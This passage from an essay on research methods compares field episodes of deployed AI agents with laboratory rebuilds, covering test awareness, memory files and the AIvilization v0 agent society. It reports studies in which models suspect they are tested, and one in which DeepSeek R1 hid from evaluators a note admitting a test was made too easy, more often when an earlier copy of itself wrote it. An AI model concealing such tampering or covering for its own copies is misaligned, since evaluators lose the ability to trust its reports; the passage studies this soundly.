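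Aditya and Gerson left out the runs in which a model mentions a test, but doing this can bias a comparison. In the UK study, goal conflict made the Claude 4.5 models more likely to suspect a test. Leaving out the runs in which they mention one would therefore remove more runs with a conflict than without, and the two remaining groups might differ in ways other than the conflict. It is better to report the results both with and without the runs that mention a test.

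Agents can suspect that they are being tested in open deployments as well as in laboratories. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agent Doug told an impostor that he might be testing it, and another agent, sami, knew early on that people were studying it. But an agent that has exchanged messages with real people for weeks has more reason to believe its surroundings are real than one that has just started in a folder of invented documents.

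### What the laboratory leaves out

| | Field episode | Rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|
| Number of observations | Usually one | Often hundreds |
| What would have happened otherwise | Unknown | Estimated from runs without the suspected cause |
| Memory | Weeks of notes, many written by the agent | Usually one session with prepared files |
| Other people | Strangers who react and may return | Prepared messages, or a model playing a person |
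| Consequences | Real money, accounts and reputations | None outside the test |
| Strongest evidence about | What happened in actual use | What changes the rate in this set-up |

Researchers can make up for some of these losses by giving a fresh agent a copy of the live agent's memory files, but they should preserve where each note came from. In one of Aditya and Gerson's scenarios, DeepSeek R1 found a note in which the author admitted making a test too easy in order to stop the evaluators from assessing models for use in autonomous weapons. R1 concealed this from the evaluators in 46.9 per cent of runs when the author was an earlier copy of itself, but in only 7.4 per cent when the author was an employee. An agent may therefore respond differently to notes it wrote itself than to the same words in a prompt.

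Järviniemi and colleagues found that Anthropic's models misbehaved more when a situation contained more irrelevant material, while Meta's misbehaved less. A live agent's context is full of old conversations and unrelated tasks, so a laboratory version that leaves these out could overstate or understate how often the agent misbehaves.

Relationships are harder to recreate. A researcher can write a file saying that a stranger has been friendly for three weeks, but the live agent may have adjusted to that person through dozens of small exchanges. She could have a model play the stranger over many sessions and check whether the length of the relationship changes the result, but the model would still not reproduce a real person's reasons for writing or their unexpected behaviour.

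### Reporting both kinds of evidence

*AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an online society in which tens of thousands of AI agents study, work and trade. The society opened to the public in late August 2025, and people can create agents and give them instructions. The paper is a useful example of how to report field and laboratory evidence on the same system because it separates observations of the public society from small controlled experiments.

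The researchers compared the full version of the agents' planning software with two versions that each lacked one component. They tested each version with 80 agents, using the same starting conditions and tasks. On a task that combined high-tech production with staying healthy, agents with the full planner reached an average education score of 20.9. Agents that could not divide their goal into parallel branches averaged 6.4, and those that could not break it down into intermediate objectives averaged 4.1. Because the agents otherwise started out alike, the missing components very probably caused most of these differences.

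The benefit depended on the task. When the researchers told agents to pursue wealth and education together, those without intermediate objectives did slightly better on education than those with the full planner.

The public data cover far more activity but support weaker causal claims. Among 11,856 employed agents, better-educated ones tended to be wealthier, with a rank correlation of 0.648. Fan and colleagues note that they designed the society to link education with jobs, so the existence of this link is not a discovery about the agents. They also report that agents receiving more human instructions showed larger short-term changes in their self-descriptions. They rightly call this an association, because people may give more instructions to agents that are already changing.

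The experiments varied the planner and not the human instructions, so they mostly address a different question from the public data. To test the effect of instructions, the researchers could send them to a random half of 80 otherwise identical agents and compare how much the two halves change their self-descriptions. A difference similar to the one in the public society would support a causal interpretation of the public data. A much smaller difference would suggest that people tend to instruct agents that are already changing, or that instructions have more effect on agents with longer histories.
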